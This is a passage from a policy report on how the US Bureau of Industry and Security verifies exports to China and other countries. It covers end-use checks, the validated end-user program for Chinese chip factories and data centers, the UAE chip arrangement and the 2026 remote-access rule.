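The June audit found that 99 of the 642 verifications had remained open for months or years. BIS had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. It had made most of the other 76 visits, but the specialists had not rated the results and submitted them for approval. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case-tracking system cannot send reminders. BIS agreed to fix its procedures but rejected the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, saying that checks are only one part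 of enforcement.

Neither of the 2026 audits gives the share of checks in China that BIS rated unfavorable, but the June audit shows that at least 13 of the 642 verifications, or 2 percent, had unfavorable or unverified results. Those 13 were among the 76 late cases, and specialists had not put the Chinese companies involved on the watch list. The true share could be much higher, because the audit does not report the results of the 543 verifications that BIS had closed.

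The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did publish results for Russia and Belarus. BIS made 676 checks related to the two countries in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and rated 38 unfavorable (6 percent) and 94 unverified (14 percent). BIS argued that the combined rate of almost 20 percent proved the checks effective. The checks did turn up suspicious buyers, but most of that 20 percent were visits officers could not complete rather than diversions they found. BIS also chose these shipments because they looked risky, so the rate cannot be applied to exports in general or to China. The auditors concluded that BIS had "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

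Of 157 checks that the auditors examined, 111 lacked supporting records in BIS's central system, and for seven the specialists could find no documents at all. Some specialists kept customer emails, invoices and sales contracts outside the system. The auditors worried that BIS would lose evidence. Scattered records also put the companies' trade secrets at risk.

### Predictable visits and informative refusals

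Critics argue that arranging a visit through a ministry gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare. Defenders usually reply that even an announced visit forces the buyer to either produce the goods or refuse, and that a refusal is a warning sign and gives BIS grounds to punish the buyer.

A blocked visit is stronger evidence that a company diverts goods when the ministry blocks visits selectively. Suppose that one company in five diverts goods, and that the ministry blocks half the visits to those companies but only one in twenty of the visits to honest ones. A blocked visit then raises the probability of diversion from 20 percent to about 71 percent. If the ministry blocks every visit, as Kurland says it did before October 2022, the probability stays at 20 percent. BIS could therefore learn something about Chinese policy from the long refusal, but almost nothing about the 31 organizations it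 listed. Now that China allows most visits, a refusal should be more revealing.

Penalties also have to follow when BIS cannot verify a party. In the Russia-related cases, BIS added only 8 of the 94 unverified parties to the Unverified List. Listing was optional, but specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated 19 more. One company had not answered the request for a check and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

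When BIS does punish refusals, a company that has diverted its goods is better off accepting the visit and staging it. This is hard with a large chipmaking machine, which is heavy and connected to the factory's gas and power lines, so a buyer who has resold one would struggle to put it back in 60 days. Servers are easier to borrow or imitate, as the alleged replicas in the Super Micro case suggest. Shorter notice would make borrowing and imitation harder. It would do much less against remote diversion, because a forbidden customer can log off in minutes and the standard check does not cover usage logs.

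## The validated end-user program for chip factories in China

An end-use check follows goods to a buyer, usually under a license for a particular sale. In June 2007, BIS created a program that instead vets the buyer in advance. A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that the US government has approved to receive listed American goods without a separate license for each shipment. In return, the company agrees to let BIS review its records and to accept visits by US officials ("on-site reviews"). Chip factories in China held this status from October 2007 until the end of 2025. The program is the closest American precedent for letting a known site in a rival state operate under continuing checks.

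Two companies told GAO, which reported on the program in September 2008, that validated status made long-term planning easier by removing some of the uncertainty of licensing. Commerce hoped to spend less time on familiar buyers and more on little-known ones. One of its directors doubted this would happen, because license applications were rising every year and the program might only help staff keep up.

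### How a company was approved

The company, or someone applying for it, sent Commerce a list of the goods it wanted and the sites that would receive them, along with a commitment to accept visits. Commerce then conducted a review in four parts, as GAO described it:

- Compliance: who owns the company, how it is organized, whether it has followed US export rules, and how it plans to follow the program's rules.
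- Enforcement: whether the application matches the company's licensing history, and whether investigators hold anything against it.
- Item and end use: whether the goods make sense for the stated purpose and the company's business.
- Intelligence: what the intelligence agencies know about the parties.

The application next went to the End-User Review Committee, which Commerce chairs and whose other members are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee has 30 days to decide once its members have the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. The committee must vote unanimously to admit a company or add goods to an approval, but it can remove either by majority vote. A department that disagrees can appeal to a more senior committee.

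These voting rules favor caution, since a single department can block a company's admission but can't prevent its removal alone. Removal is a mild penalty, though, because the company goes back to needing licenses, like most of its competitors, and can still get them.

The committee could ask for a visit before approving a company. It did not do so for the first five companies. Officials told GAO this was because committee members already knew them from years of license applications.

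| | Individual license | VEU status |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The exporter | The company that receives the goods |
| What it covers | Specified goods from one exporter to one recipient | Any goods on the company's approved list, from any supplier |
| How long it lasts | Usually two years | Indefinitely, unless the committee revokes it |
| How officials check | Post-shipment verification in some cases | Regular desk reviews, and on-site reviews in some cases |

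A VEU in China certifies that it will use the goods only at approved sites and only for civilian purposes. BIS's rules allow companies in India, the other eligible country, to use them for military purposes as well. A VEU may use or consume the goods at a site it owns or effectively controls, but it needs BIS's authorization to pass them on.

Commerce approved each company in an advisory opinion, where it also set further conditions. According to GAO, these could limit the kinds of chips a factory made with the equipment and require the company to screen its customers, keep certain records or file reports.

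### Checking what a factory makes

An inspector can fairly easily confirm that a large chipmaking machine is where it should be. Confirming that it serves only civilian purposes is harder, because the same machine can make chips for phones or for radars, and the chips leave the building. The inspector has to find out which chips the factory made and who bought them.

One possible condition is a limit on feature size, the size of the transistors and other components on a chip. Smaller features allow more powerful chips, so the limit can hold back a factory's most advanced work. It is much less useful for keeping chips out of weapons, because a factory could comply and still supply the army. GAO pointed out that military systems generally use older technology, and that Chinese factories in 2002 could already make chips more advanced than those in some of the most advanced US weapons.

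Commerce expected companies to have systems that demonstrated civilian use, such as order-tracking software that visiting officials could use to verify the customer list. It let each company decide how to meet this requirement. A customer list is good evidence of civilian use if the factory sells directly to makers of televisions or cars, but much weaker evidence if it sells through distributors, because the final user may not appear in the factory's records.

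Commerce described three layers of review to GAO:

1. Twice a year, it reviewed each company using public data, the company's own reports, intelligence assessments and information from BIS's enforcement staff.
2. Six months after the company received its first shipment under the program, and every six months from then on, it made a second review that also used export declarations and data from US exporters.
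3. If these desk reviews gave the committee reason to want more, it could order an on-site review.

On this schedule, Commerce would make at least ten desk reviews a year for the first five companies, and up to twenty once all of them were receiving goods. Commerce set no minimum number of visits. Officials said they might choose companies by the volume of goods, the location of the site, the military usefulness of the items, ownership, licensing history and intelligence.

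The export declarations are the best feature of the desk reviews, because they come from the sellers. If a company's records omit a machine that a supplier declared, Commerce can find the discrepancy without a site visit. The program's rules also require suppliers to tell the company in writing which goods they are sending under its VEU status, so the company cannot easily claim that it didn't know. But these records cover only what arrived, so a factory that misuses a machine may still have perfect import records.

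Desk reviews also cover only part of a factory. In 2006, Chinese chipmakers bought nearly 97 percent of their equipment by value from foreign suppliers, including European and Japanese ones, which could sell without any American conditions. They could also buy older, used machines. To know whether an American machine had helped make a particular chip, inspectors would have to follow production through more than 250 steps.

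### Approvals without a visit agreement

Commerce approved the first five companies in October 2007. Three of them could receive chipmaking equipment or materials: Applied Materials China, Shanghai Hua Hong NEC Electronics and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the largest and most advanced chipmaker in China. The other two, National Semiconductor and BHA Aerocomposite Parts, were eligible for other goods. Together the five accounted for 18 percent of the value of licensed US trade with China in 2006.

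All five companies had promised to accept on-site reviews, but Washington and Beijing had not agreed on how to conduct them. Under the permission rule that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce announced the same month, the companies could not keep this promise on their own. The ministry also asked the U.S. Commerce Department not to approve any more companies until the two governments had settled the terms.

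In March 2008, a senior ministry official told GAO that China would accept reviews under either the 2004 understanding on end-use visits or a new agreement. Commerce asked to conduct one review under the 2004 terms as a stopgap. Unlike the VEU rules, those terms required an End-User Statement from the ministry, so in April Commerce asked the five companies to obtain the statements voluntarily. One company said that some of its suppliers then shipped under ordinary licenses instead to avoid the extra paperwork.

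The two governments then postponed the one planned review while they negotiated. It is not clear how Commerce would have conducted it. In April 2008, ten months after the program began, officials circulated draft procedures for choosing companies, but the departments had still not agreed on them in September. BIS's export control officer in Beijing told GAO that she did not know of any procedures for the reviews themselves. GAO's staff visited all three chip companies while preparing their report, but only to ask about the program, not to audit the companies.

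By June 2008, only one of the three chip companies had received anything under the program, and those shipments made up about 6 percent of US exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The rest still went under licenses. Any damage from the missing visits was probably small, mostly because few exporters had used the program.

### Commerce's reply to GAO

GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program in China until it had both an agreement on visits and procedures for conducting them. Christopher Wall, the assistant secretary for export administration, replied that the report's "fundamental premise" was incorrect. He argued that the 2004 understanding covered every export control inspection in China, including visits to VEUs, and noted that the Chinese government agreed. He said BIS was seeking a separate agreement only because the End-User Statements were cumbersome. He also said that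 general procedures already existed and that BIS had to write the specific ones for each company.

Commerce also objected to GAO calling the companies "trusted", because they had passed a rigorous screening, and to GAO calling them Chinese. Two were subsidiaries of American companies, two were joint ventures with partial Chinese ownership, and one was listed in New York and Hong Kong.

GAO agreed to describe them as companies in China, but noted that Commerce officials had used the word "trusted", including before Congress that April. On the main dispute, GAO answered that the 2004 route worked only if a company volunteered to obtain a statement, so a company could block a visit by doing nothing. It added that Commerce had repeatedly told its staff that end-use checks and on-site reviews were separate activities with different purposes, so GAO found it odd to rely on the procedures for one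 to conduct the other. Commerce had refused to show GAO its draft procedures for choosing companies, but had offered to show it the classified 2004 understanding.

GAO had the stronger argument. According to *VEU Deal with Chinese Could Clear Five More Applications* (2009), a report in the Washington trade newsletter WTTL, the 2004 understanding allowed only physical checks that goods were in the right place and in approved use. At a chip factory, the important evidence is in the order books. WTTL also reported that BIS threatened to suspend the program if China would not agree to audits. Commerce had rejected a similar step when GAO proposed it, but was right that the negotiations were nearly finished.

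### The agreement of January 2009

Wall signed the agreement in Beijing at midnight on January 12, 2009, eight days before the Bush administration left office. According to WTTL, the agreement allowed BIS to audit the companies' compliance records and interview their employees.

The program had been close to collapse. According to the US-China Business Council, BIS had reportedly stopped accepting applications in mid-2008 and disbanded the office that coordinated the committee's work. Export Law Blog cited a Washington Times report that the government might end the program before the change of administration, and noted criticism that China was keeping investigators out.

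China had much to lose if that happened. Five more companies had passed the American reviews and were waiting only for a settlement on audits. One BIS source told WTTL that the ten companies would account for about 90 percent of exports to China that needed a BIS license, though Commerce had given GAO a figure of 40 percent. On either figure, Beijing could gain easier access to American technology for some of the country's largest buyers. The threat of losing that trade seems to have helped, as it did with end-use checks in 2022, although WTTL's account came mainly from the American side.

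The text of the agreement is classified. BIS's *BIS Announces Full Implementation of the Validated End-User Program for China* (2009), issued the next day, mentions agreement on procedures but does not describe them. BIS's *Addition to the List of Validated End-Users*, a later rule that admitted another company, adds that BIS will inform the Chinese ministry if it decides that an on-site review is warranted. BIS did not say how much notice it would give or whether Chinese officials could attend. A surprise visit seems unlikely under this arrangement. Short notice would matter less for an audit than for a count of servers, because it is harder to invent years of consistent orders, invoices and production records than to borrow equipment for a day.

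### What is public about the reviews

Commerce officials later told GAO that they had begun on-site reviews, and GAO closed both of its recommendations as implemented. GAO's note does not give the number of reviews, the companies visited, the notice they received or the findings. The 2009 announcement, the program's rules and the 2025 rule that revoked the Korean companies' status do not give these details either. These documents are not enough to calculate how often BIS visited a factory or how many violations it found per visit.

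It is also unclear whether the reviews continued while China was refusing end-use checks before October 2022. China might have kept allowing VEU reviews because a separate 2009 agreement covered them, or it might have blocked them along with the checks.

Some of this secrecy has a legal basis. Commerce treated the advisory opinions as protected under the Export Administration Act of 1979, which barred their release unless the authorities decided that disclosure was in the national interest. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which largely replaced the 1979 act, has a similar protection. GAO noted that the advisory opinions also specify what an on-site review may include. The terms of access may therefore differ between factories, and outsiders cannot see them.

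BIS publishes each company's name, its approved sites and the types of goods it may receive. A competitor can thus learn what classes of equipment a factory may import, but not its production limits, its customers' names or the results of a review, which are legitimate trade secrets. A chipmaker would be much less willing to open its order books if rivals could later read about them, and its customers might leave. As with end-use checks, protecting these secrets does not justify withholding the total number of visits.

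The protection keeps information from the public, but the factory still has to trust the US government, and the committee that sees the results includes the Department of Defense. BIS's rules for the program do not limit what visiting officials may copy or take away. If the advisory opinions or the classified agreement contain such limits, only the governments and perhaps the companies know them.

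### The charge of military ties

In 2008, the Wisconsin Project, the think tank that had opposed the Cray sale to India, argued that the committee had approved the wrong companies. According to the US-China Business Council, the think tank alleged that two of the first five companies had ties to the Chinese military. A third company shared an address with the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation, which the State Department sanctioned from 2006 to 2008.

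These allegations concerned the companies' connections, not a particular machine that had gone missing or made military chips, so they were mainly a criticism of the vetting. Commerce's four-part review covered ownership and intelligence, so the reviewers either missed the ties or knew about them and considered them acceptable. The second is more likely where the ties ran through shareholders, because Commerce knew that two of the companies were partly Chinese-owned. A link to the Chinese state or its defense industry is by itself weak evidence of diversion, because many large industrial companies in China have some such link. A shared address is weaker evidence still, since unrelated companies often share a building.

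But the allegations made the missing visits more serious. A government that wants to trade with a company that has a military shareholder needs to see who buys the company's products, and Commerce could not yet send anyone to check when the Wisconsin Project presented its case.

SMIC, one of the five companies that the government had chosen for their civilian record, received American equipment under the program until December 2016, when BIS removed it from the list. According to BIS's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the company had asked to leave, and the change was "not in response to activities of concern". In December 2020, however, BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, citing evidence of its dealings with China's military industry.

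This does not prove that the program missed a diversion, because four years had passed and BIS did not say publicly that SMIC had misused VEU equipment while it was in the program. If the dealings began before 2016, the reviewers either missed or tolerated them, but if they began later, the committee's original judgment may have been sound at the time. Even then, the case shows a weakness in approving a buyer on its record. Chipmaking machines last for many years, and their owner can change its customers, its ambitions or its relationship with the state. SMIC could keep the factories it had equipped under the program after leaving it.

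### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

In the program's last years, the dispute was mainly about factories owned by South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Samsung's Chinese plant was already on the list in May 2014, according to a rule summarized in Visual Compliance's *Amendments to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2014). SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory-chip maker, was on the list before SMIC left it, according to another Visual Compliance summary.

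The status became much more valuable after October 2022, when the United States sharply restricted sales of advanced chipmaking technology to China. BIS first gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole, Plans to Delist Samsung, SK Hynix* (2025). In 2023, BIS expanded the VEU program so that selected foreign chipmakers could receive most American goods, software and technology for their Chinese factories without licenses. The program's rules exempt these companies from some of the new restrictions.

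The Nanjing plant of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips that other firms design, joined the program in May 2024. TSMC told the Taipei Times (2024) that its VEU status replaced temporary letters that Commerce had issued since October 2022.

These companies posed a different risk from SMIC. They are based in places that depend on the United States for security, and they had a great deal to lose if American suppliers cut them off, so they were unlikely to supply the Chinese military on purpose. But a factory in China trains local engineers, can supply local customers and adds to the country's production, even if its owner obeys every rule. An on-site review can check whether a company has kept its promises, but it does little about these effects when the promises allow them.

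BIS announced the end of the arrangement on August 29, 2025. Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed Samsung's Chinese company, one of SK Hynix's Chinese companies, and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian) from the list, effective December 31. SK Hynix had already acquired the Dalian factory from Intel earlier that year, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*. The announcement did not name TSMC, but TSMC disclosed that its Nanjing plant would also lose its status on December 31.

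BIS gave its reason for the rule in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), rather than in the rule itself. It called the program a "Biden-era loophole" that gave a few foreign companies a privilege no American-owned chip factory in China had. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said such loopholes put US companies at a competitive disadvantage. The "Biden-era loophole" description fits the 2023 expansion but not the whole program. The Bush administration created the program, which first admitted two subsidiaries of American companies.

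BIS said it would license what the companies needed to operate their existing factories in China, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology. It expected the change to produce 1,000 more license applications a year. In December 2025, it adopted a simpler method, granting Samsung and SK Hynix annual licenses to bring chipmaking equipment into China in 2026, according to two people quoted in The Standard's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC received an annual license for Nanjing, which it said allowed deliveries "without the need for individual vendor licenses" (Jin and Lee, 2025, *US grants annual approval to TSMC for chipmaking tool exports to China*).

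In practice, an annual license is quite similar to VEU status, except that it expires. Under the old program, a company kept its privilege until a majority of the committee voted to remove it. Now the company must reapply each year, and BIS can demand records or a visit before granting a new license. TSMC's statement does not mention on-site reviews, so it is unclear whether BIS does this.

The ban on expansion and upgrades would give inspectors something more definite to check than civilian use. They could compare the number of silicon wafers a factory processes each month, its installed machines and the feature size of its chips with the previous year's figures. Replacement machines could still cause disputes, because a new machine may work faster or more precisely than the worn-out one, so routine maintenance can gradually increase a factory's capacity.

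This distinction mattered in a November 2026 dispute over the Dalian plant. SK Hynix wanted to import American equipment to make more flash memory there, and hoped the revenue would help pay for a possible $45 billion investment in New York. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, an opinion article that draws on a Reuters report, writes that Commerce was reluctant because the machines might expand capacity or make upgrades possible. Wang (2026), in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*, adds that the company faced a year-end deadline for a tax incentive.

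Inspectors could not have resolved this dispute, because SK Hynix was open about wanting to produce more. Commerce was controlling the factory by withholding equipment, which requires no visit and no Chinese consent. This works while a factory needs new American machines. It gives much less control over how the factory uses machines it already has, so the government still needs records or inspectors for that.

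### Did a visit lead to any removal?

Most of the known removals have a corporate or commercial explanation. Hua Hong NEC, one of the first five VEUs, left the list after merging with another, Grace Semiconductor. According to BIS's *Addition, Removals, and Revisions to the List of Validated End-Users*, neither still existed as an independent company. BIS's *Amendment to Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2011) removed National Semiconductor less than two months after Texas Instruments bought it, probably because of the takeover. SMIC asked to be removed. BIS publicly justified the 2025 revocations on grounds of competition, and neither the rule nor the press release mentions a violation or a visit.

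The removals of December 2024 are the most likely exception. BIS (2024) removed three companies from the program in a rule that mainly added companies to the Entity List or changed their entries. BIS said the companies on the Entity List were involved in advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, or had supported China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. The rule's summary does not explain the three VEU removals, but their inclusion in this rule suggests a security concern. Even so, BIS could have got its information from intelligence, a desk review or public sources as easily as from a visit.

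None of BIS's stated reasons for these removals refers to anything an inspector found at a factory. This is only weak evidence that the reviews found nothing, because BIS could deal with a violation privately by tightening a company's conditions or removing a single item from its approved list. A company that expected to lose a vote could also ask to leave first, and the public notice might then mention only that request.

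## Permits for foreign data centers, the 2024 program and what replaced it

In October 2024, BIS extended the validated end-user program from chip factories to data centers. Since October 2023, exporters had needed licenses to send advanced AI chips to many countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and BIS wanted a faster route for operators it trusted. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) let an approved data center receive chips, servers and most other controlled equipment it needed without a license for each shipment. In return, the operator had to disclose its customers, report twice a year and allow US officials on site.

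### Who could apply, and what they had to reveal

Data centers could apply from any country where advanced chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. That exception ruled out China, where the factory program had mostly operated, so the data center program was never a way to permit data centers in a rival state. Its purpose was to stop rivals from getting American chips through friendlier countries. Malaysia and Singapore also fell outside the program, because most buyers there did not yet need a license and so had nothing to gain from it.

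Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevented it. They also had to describe any dealings with governments, armed forces and companies on the US blacklists. For each site, they had to explain the physical security, the network, the rules for staff access, and how they logged activity and checked tenants' identities.

The application requirements called for the operator to have a plan to keep Chinese-made equipment and Chinese vendors out of the data center, though BIS's introduction refers only to "prohibited" technology and vendors. An operator with Chinese network switches would presumably have had to replace them.

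The technology control plan would probably have been the most useful document for an inspector, because in it the operator stated how much compute each use required. An inspector could compare that figure with the logs. If a customer's declared work needed 500 chips and the logs showed 5,000, the inspector would have a discrepancy to pursue, even without knowing what the customer was computing.

BIS did not expect a rush. Its estimate of the paperwork assumed ten applications.

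### How the terms differed from those for factories

| | Chip factories | Data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible countries | China and India | Countries where advanced chips needed a license, except those in Group D:5 |
| Customers | No list in the application | List of current and potential customers |
| Security and suppliers | No standard plan | Detailed plans for both |
| Host government | No assurances in the original rules | Assurances of safe and secure use |
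| Reports by the company | Only if its own approval required them | Every six months |
| On-site reviews | Company must accept them; no minimum number | Company must accept them; no minimum number |
| Moving the equipment within the country | With BIS's authorization | Only to another approved site of the same company |

The assurances from the host government addressed the main weakness of the factory program, in which companies had promised to accept visits that the Chinese ministry could then block. Under the 2024 rule, an interested company's government had to approach the Commerce and State Departments before approval. However, BIS asked for assurances about the "safe and secure use" of the technology and did not specify that they include a promise to admit inspectors. The two governments could have negotiated such a promise, but without one, an operator could again have agreed to a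 visit that its government refused.

The half-yearly reports were a clear improvement because they gave BIS an up-to-date inventory, which inspectors usually lack. By January 15 and July 15, the operator had to report its inventory, each item's arrival date and recipient, how it was using its compute, and how much each customer was using. Companies that re-exported goods to the data center also had to report the quantities every six months, so BIS could check part of the inventory against their reports. BIS could not check the customer list this way, because only the operator knew who was logging in.

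BIS wrote much less about the visits. The operator had to let officials review its records on site and verify that it was meeting its conditions, and the committee could ask for a visit before approving an operator. BIS said reviews should guard against misuse of computing power as well as diversion of hardware, which goes further than a normal end-use check. But the Federal Register text does not set a notice period, give inspectors a right to test the machines, or limit what they may copy. BIS planned to tailor the conditions in each approval letter. Its examples included a ban on access by people working for countries of concern and a cap on the computing power the operator could sell to them.

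Under both programs, the conditions attached to an item ended if it no longer needed a license, although BIS could still review records of earlier shipments. This clause would have mattered more for chips than for factory tools, because chips age quickly. When the government raises the performance threshold for its controls, thousands of installed chips could drop out of an inspection agreement at once.

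No data center seems to have joined the program. Suppliers could use it only for companies named on a list in the regulations, so any approval would soon have become public. The list that BIS printed with the rule contains the factory program's companies, and no data center is known to have been added later. The terms for visits therefore remained untested, and there is no record of how well visits would have detected violations.

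### The AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 to 2026

Applicants had little time before the rules changed. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on the weights of certain advanced AI models. Under this "AI Diffusion Rule", exporters would need a license to ship advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have largely free access, while more than 120 other countries would face national limits on how much compute they could import.

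The rule also split the data center program in two, as *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. A "universal" validated end user, from the United States or certain allied and partner countries, could obtain a single authorization to build data centers around the world. A "national" validated end user, from any country not under a US arms embargo, could build only in specified locations. Neither type could build in a country under such an embargo.

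Universal status would have changed the purpose of inspections. Under the October 2024 rule, BIS knew the address of a data center before approving it. A universal end user could choose later sites after its approval, so BIS would have had to use visits and reports to make some of the checks it had previously made in advance. Checking whether a country was below its national limit would also have required adding up the chips of all its operators.

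None of this took effect. Companies would generally have had to comply from May 15, 2025, and the basic security duties for validated end users were to start in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13, two days before the first deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

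The text of the regulation remained in place for another eighteen months because the announcement did not repeal it. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of GAO to determine whether the announcement counted as a "rule", a question that bears on Congress's power to review it. During this period, the regulations still contained a program for data center operators seeking validated status, but in a version that BIS had said it would not enforce.

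BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that introduced the controls on remote access. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept a few parts of the rule, including a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the US controls on foreign-made chips.

The 2024 data center program apparently did not survive. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the whole data center framework from the section on validated end users. This is not certain, because Gayed treats the framework as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, although it was three months older. BIS could in principle have removed the 2025 changes and restored the 2024 text. The practical difference is small, since no operator is known to have held validated end user status under the program.

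### The March 2026 draft

Before the repeal, the Trump administration considered a replacement that included inspections. A March 2026 draft would have introduced US site visits for installations approaching 200,000 chips. BIS had sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on February 26, and the White House announced on March 13 that BIS had withdrawn it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The withdrawn rule was probably the same draft, because the government had described the planned rule as a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad.

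Limiting visits to the largest sites had some merit as a way to use inspectors' time. Running 200,000 H200s takes about 140 megawatts before cooling, and few sites in the world are that large, so BIS could have visited all of them regularly with the handful of officers it has abroad. But an installation of 50,000 chips, which is easily large enough for serious AI work, would have been well below the threshold for visits. Unless BIS counted neighboring sites together, an operator could also have avoided visits by building two data centers instead of one.

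No general replacement followed. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would concentrate on new rules. The first large example of this approach applied to a single country.

### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation that included a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster. If half of that gigawatt reaches the chips, it could power about 700,000 H200s. The UAE is an American defense partner, so the main concern is that the chips, or access to them, could pass to China.

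BIS set the terms in a rule that took effect on July 10, 2026. Advanced chips for the UAE still need a license in general, but BIS made an exception for a list of approved organizations. A shipment qualifies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. It has three kinds of members:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify through them.
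- Two AI companies based in the UAE. Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it or they "become US companies" first.
- Subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies.

BIS did not define what it means to become a US company. One possible reason for the condition is that the US government can demand an American company's records through American courts, even when the servers are in Abu Dhabi. It can already do this with the cloud companies on the list. The records would include much of what a visitor most needs, such as contracts, bills and usage logs. The US could get them without the UAE government's consent to a visit, although someone would still have to go to Abu Dhabi to count the chips.

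The approvals for government agencies are the hardest to check. An army is unlikely to let foreign officials read its logs, and even if it did, they might learn little about the purpose of classified work. BIS seems to have accepted this risk for political reasons, since the rule is also a reward to the UAE for supporting US security interests.

Morgan Lewis describes the list and its conditions in detail but mentions no right of inspection of the sites for US officials, a joint body or a private auditor. BIS can still ask for an ordinary end-use check, which needs the host's cooperation. Commerce made such visits in the UAE in the late 1990s, but auditing a gigawatt of AI servers is very different from checking a few computers.

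US law keeps the details of licenses confidential, so they may contain more demanding terms that the public does not know about, possibly including visits. BIS had attached requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion to earlier authorizations, and some UAE companies had already developed special compliance systems to meet them. Morgan Lewis expects these requirements to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region.

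BIS also warned that being on the list does not exempt an operator from its controls on particular end uses and end users. In November, BIS added its new remote access rule to those controls, so an approved operator in Abu Dhabi needs a license to sell a significant amount of compute to a Chinese company, even though it can import the chips without one.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

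Until November 2026, BIS treated the sale of computing power as a service that its export rules did not cover. It took this position in a 2009 opinion and repeated it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The new rule narrows this exemption by requiring a license for chips that an exporter knows will give companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country direct or indirect remote access to significant computing power. It does not declare remote access itself to be an export. "Knowledge" in US export rules includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs. According to Morrison Foerster, if a data center takes on such customers after delivery, even someone who had no part in the original sale can need the license.

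Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, or they may "face future export restrictions". The applications could give BIS its first useful list of foreign data centers with large Chinese customers, though it would include only those willing to identify themselves. BIS will consider applications case by case, so some of these sites may receive licenses. Visits would be a natural condition of a license, and Commerce required them for most chipmaking equipment sold to China in the 2000s.

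BIS separately introduced a license requirement for advanced chips going to the five countries it had named as diversion risks, including Malaysia. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Gayed describes as monthly. The remote access rule still applies to them, so an American-owned data center in Malaysia can use the exemption to import chips without a license unless the exporter knows that a Chinese company will use a significant share of them remotely.

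BIS relies first on the companies for all these duties. Data centers and exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by people in D:5 countries. BIS must enforce the rule, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

### About 760 chips

BIS set the limit at 12,000,000 TPP. An H200 can perform about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Then

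12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

These would fill 95 servers of eight chips each and draw around 530 kilowatts before cooling. In the Abu Dhabi data center, they would make up about a thousandth of the chips its first gigawatt could power. No visitor could notice such a small share from the building's size or electricity bill.

Because TPP measures capacity, a customer running 750 H200s day and night for a year stays below the limit, while one running 800 for an hour a day exceeds it, even though the first gets more than twenty times as much computing. This makes the limit easier to check, because an inspector only needs to know how many chips each customer can use at once, not how heavily the customer uses them.

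The rule is less clear about whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers from D:5 countries together. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" from a D:5 country and in another to "companies". If the limit applies to each customer, a data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with 700 chips each. If it applies to all of them together, two companies with 400 chips each would exceed it. Since the limit combines chips only across linked data centers, a customer could also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators.

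### Could a visitor verify the customers?

At a small site, a visitor could check compliance by elimination. Suppose a data center has 2,000 H200s, and the visitor can establish that customers with no link to a D:5 country have exclusive use of 1,300 of them. The site must then be within the limit, whoever uses the other 700, and the operator would not have to reveal every customer. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, the visitor would have to account for more than 99 percent of them, which amounts to a full audit.

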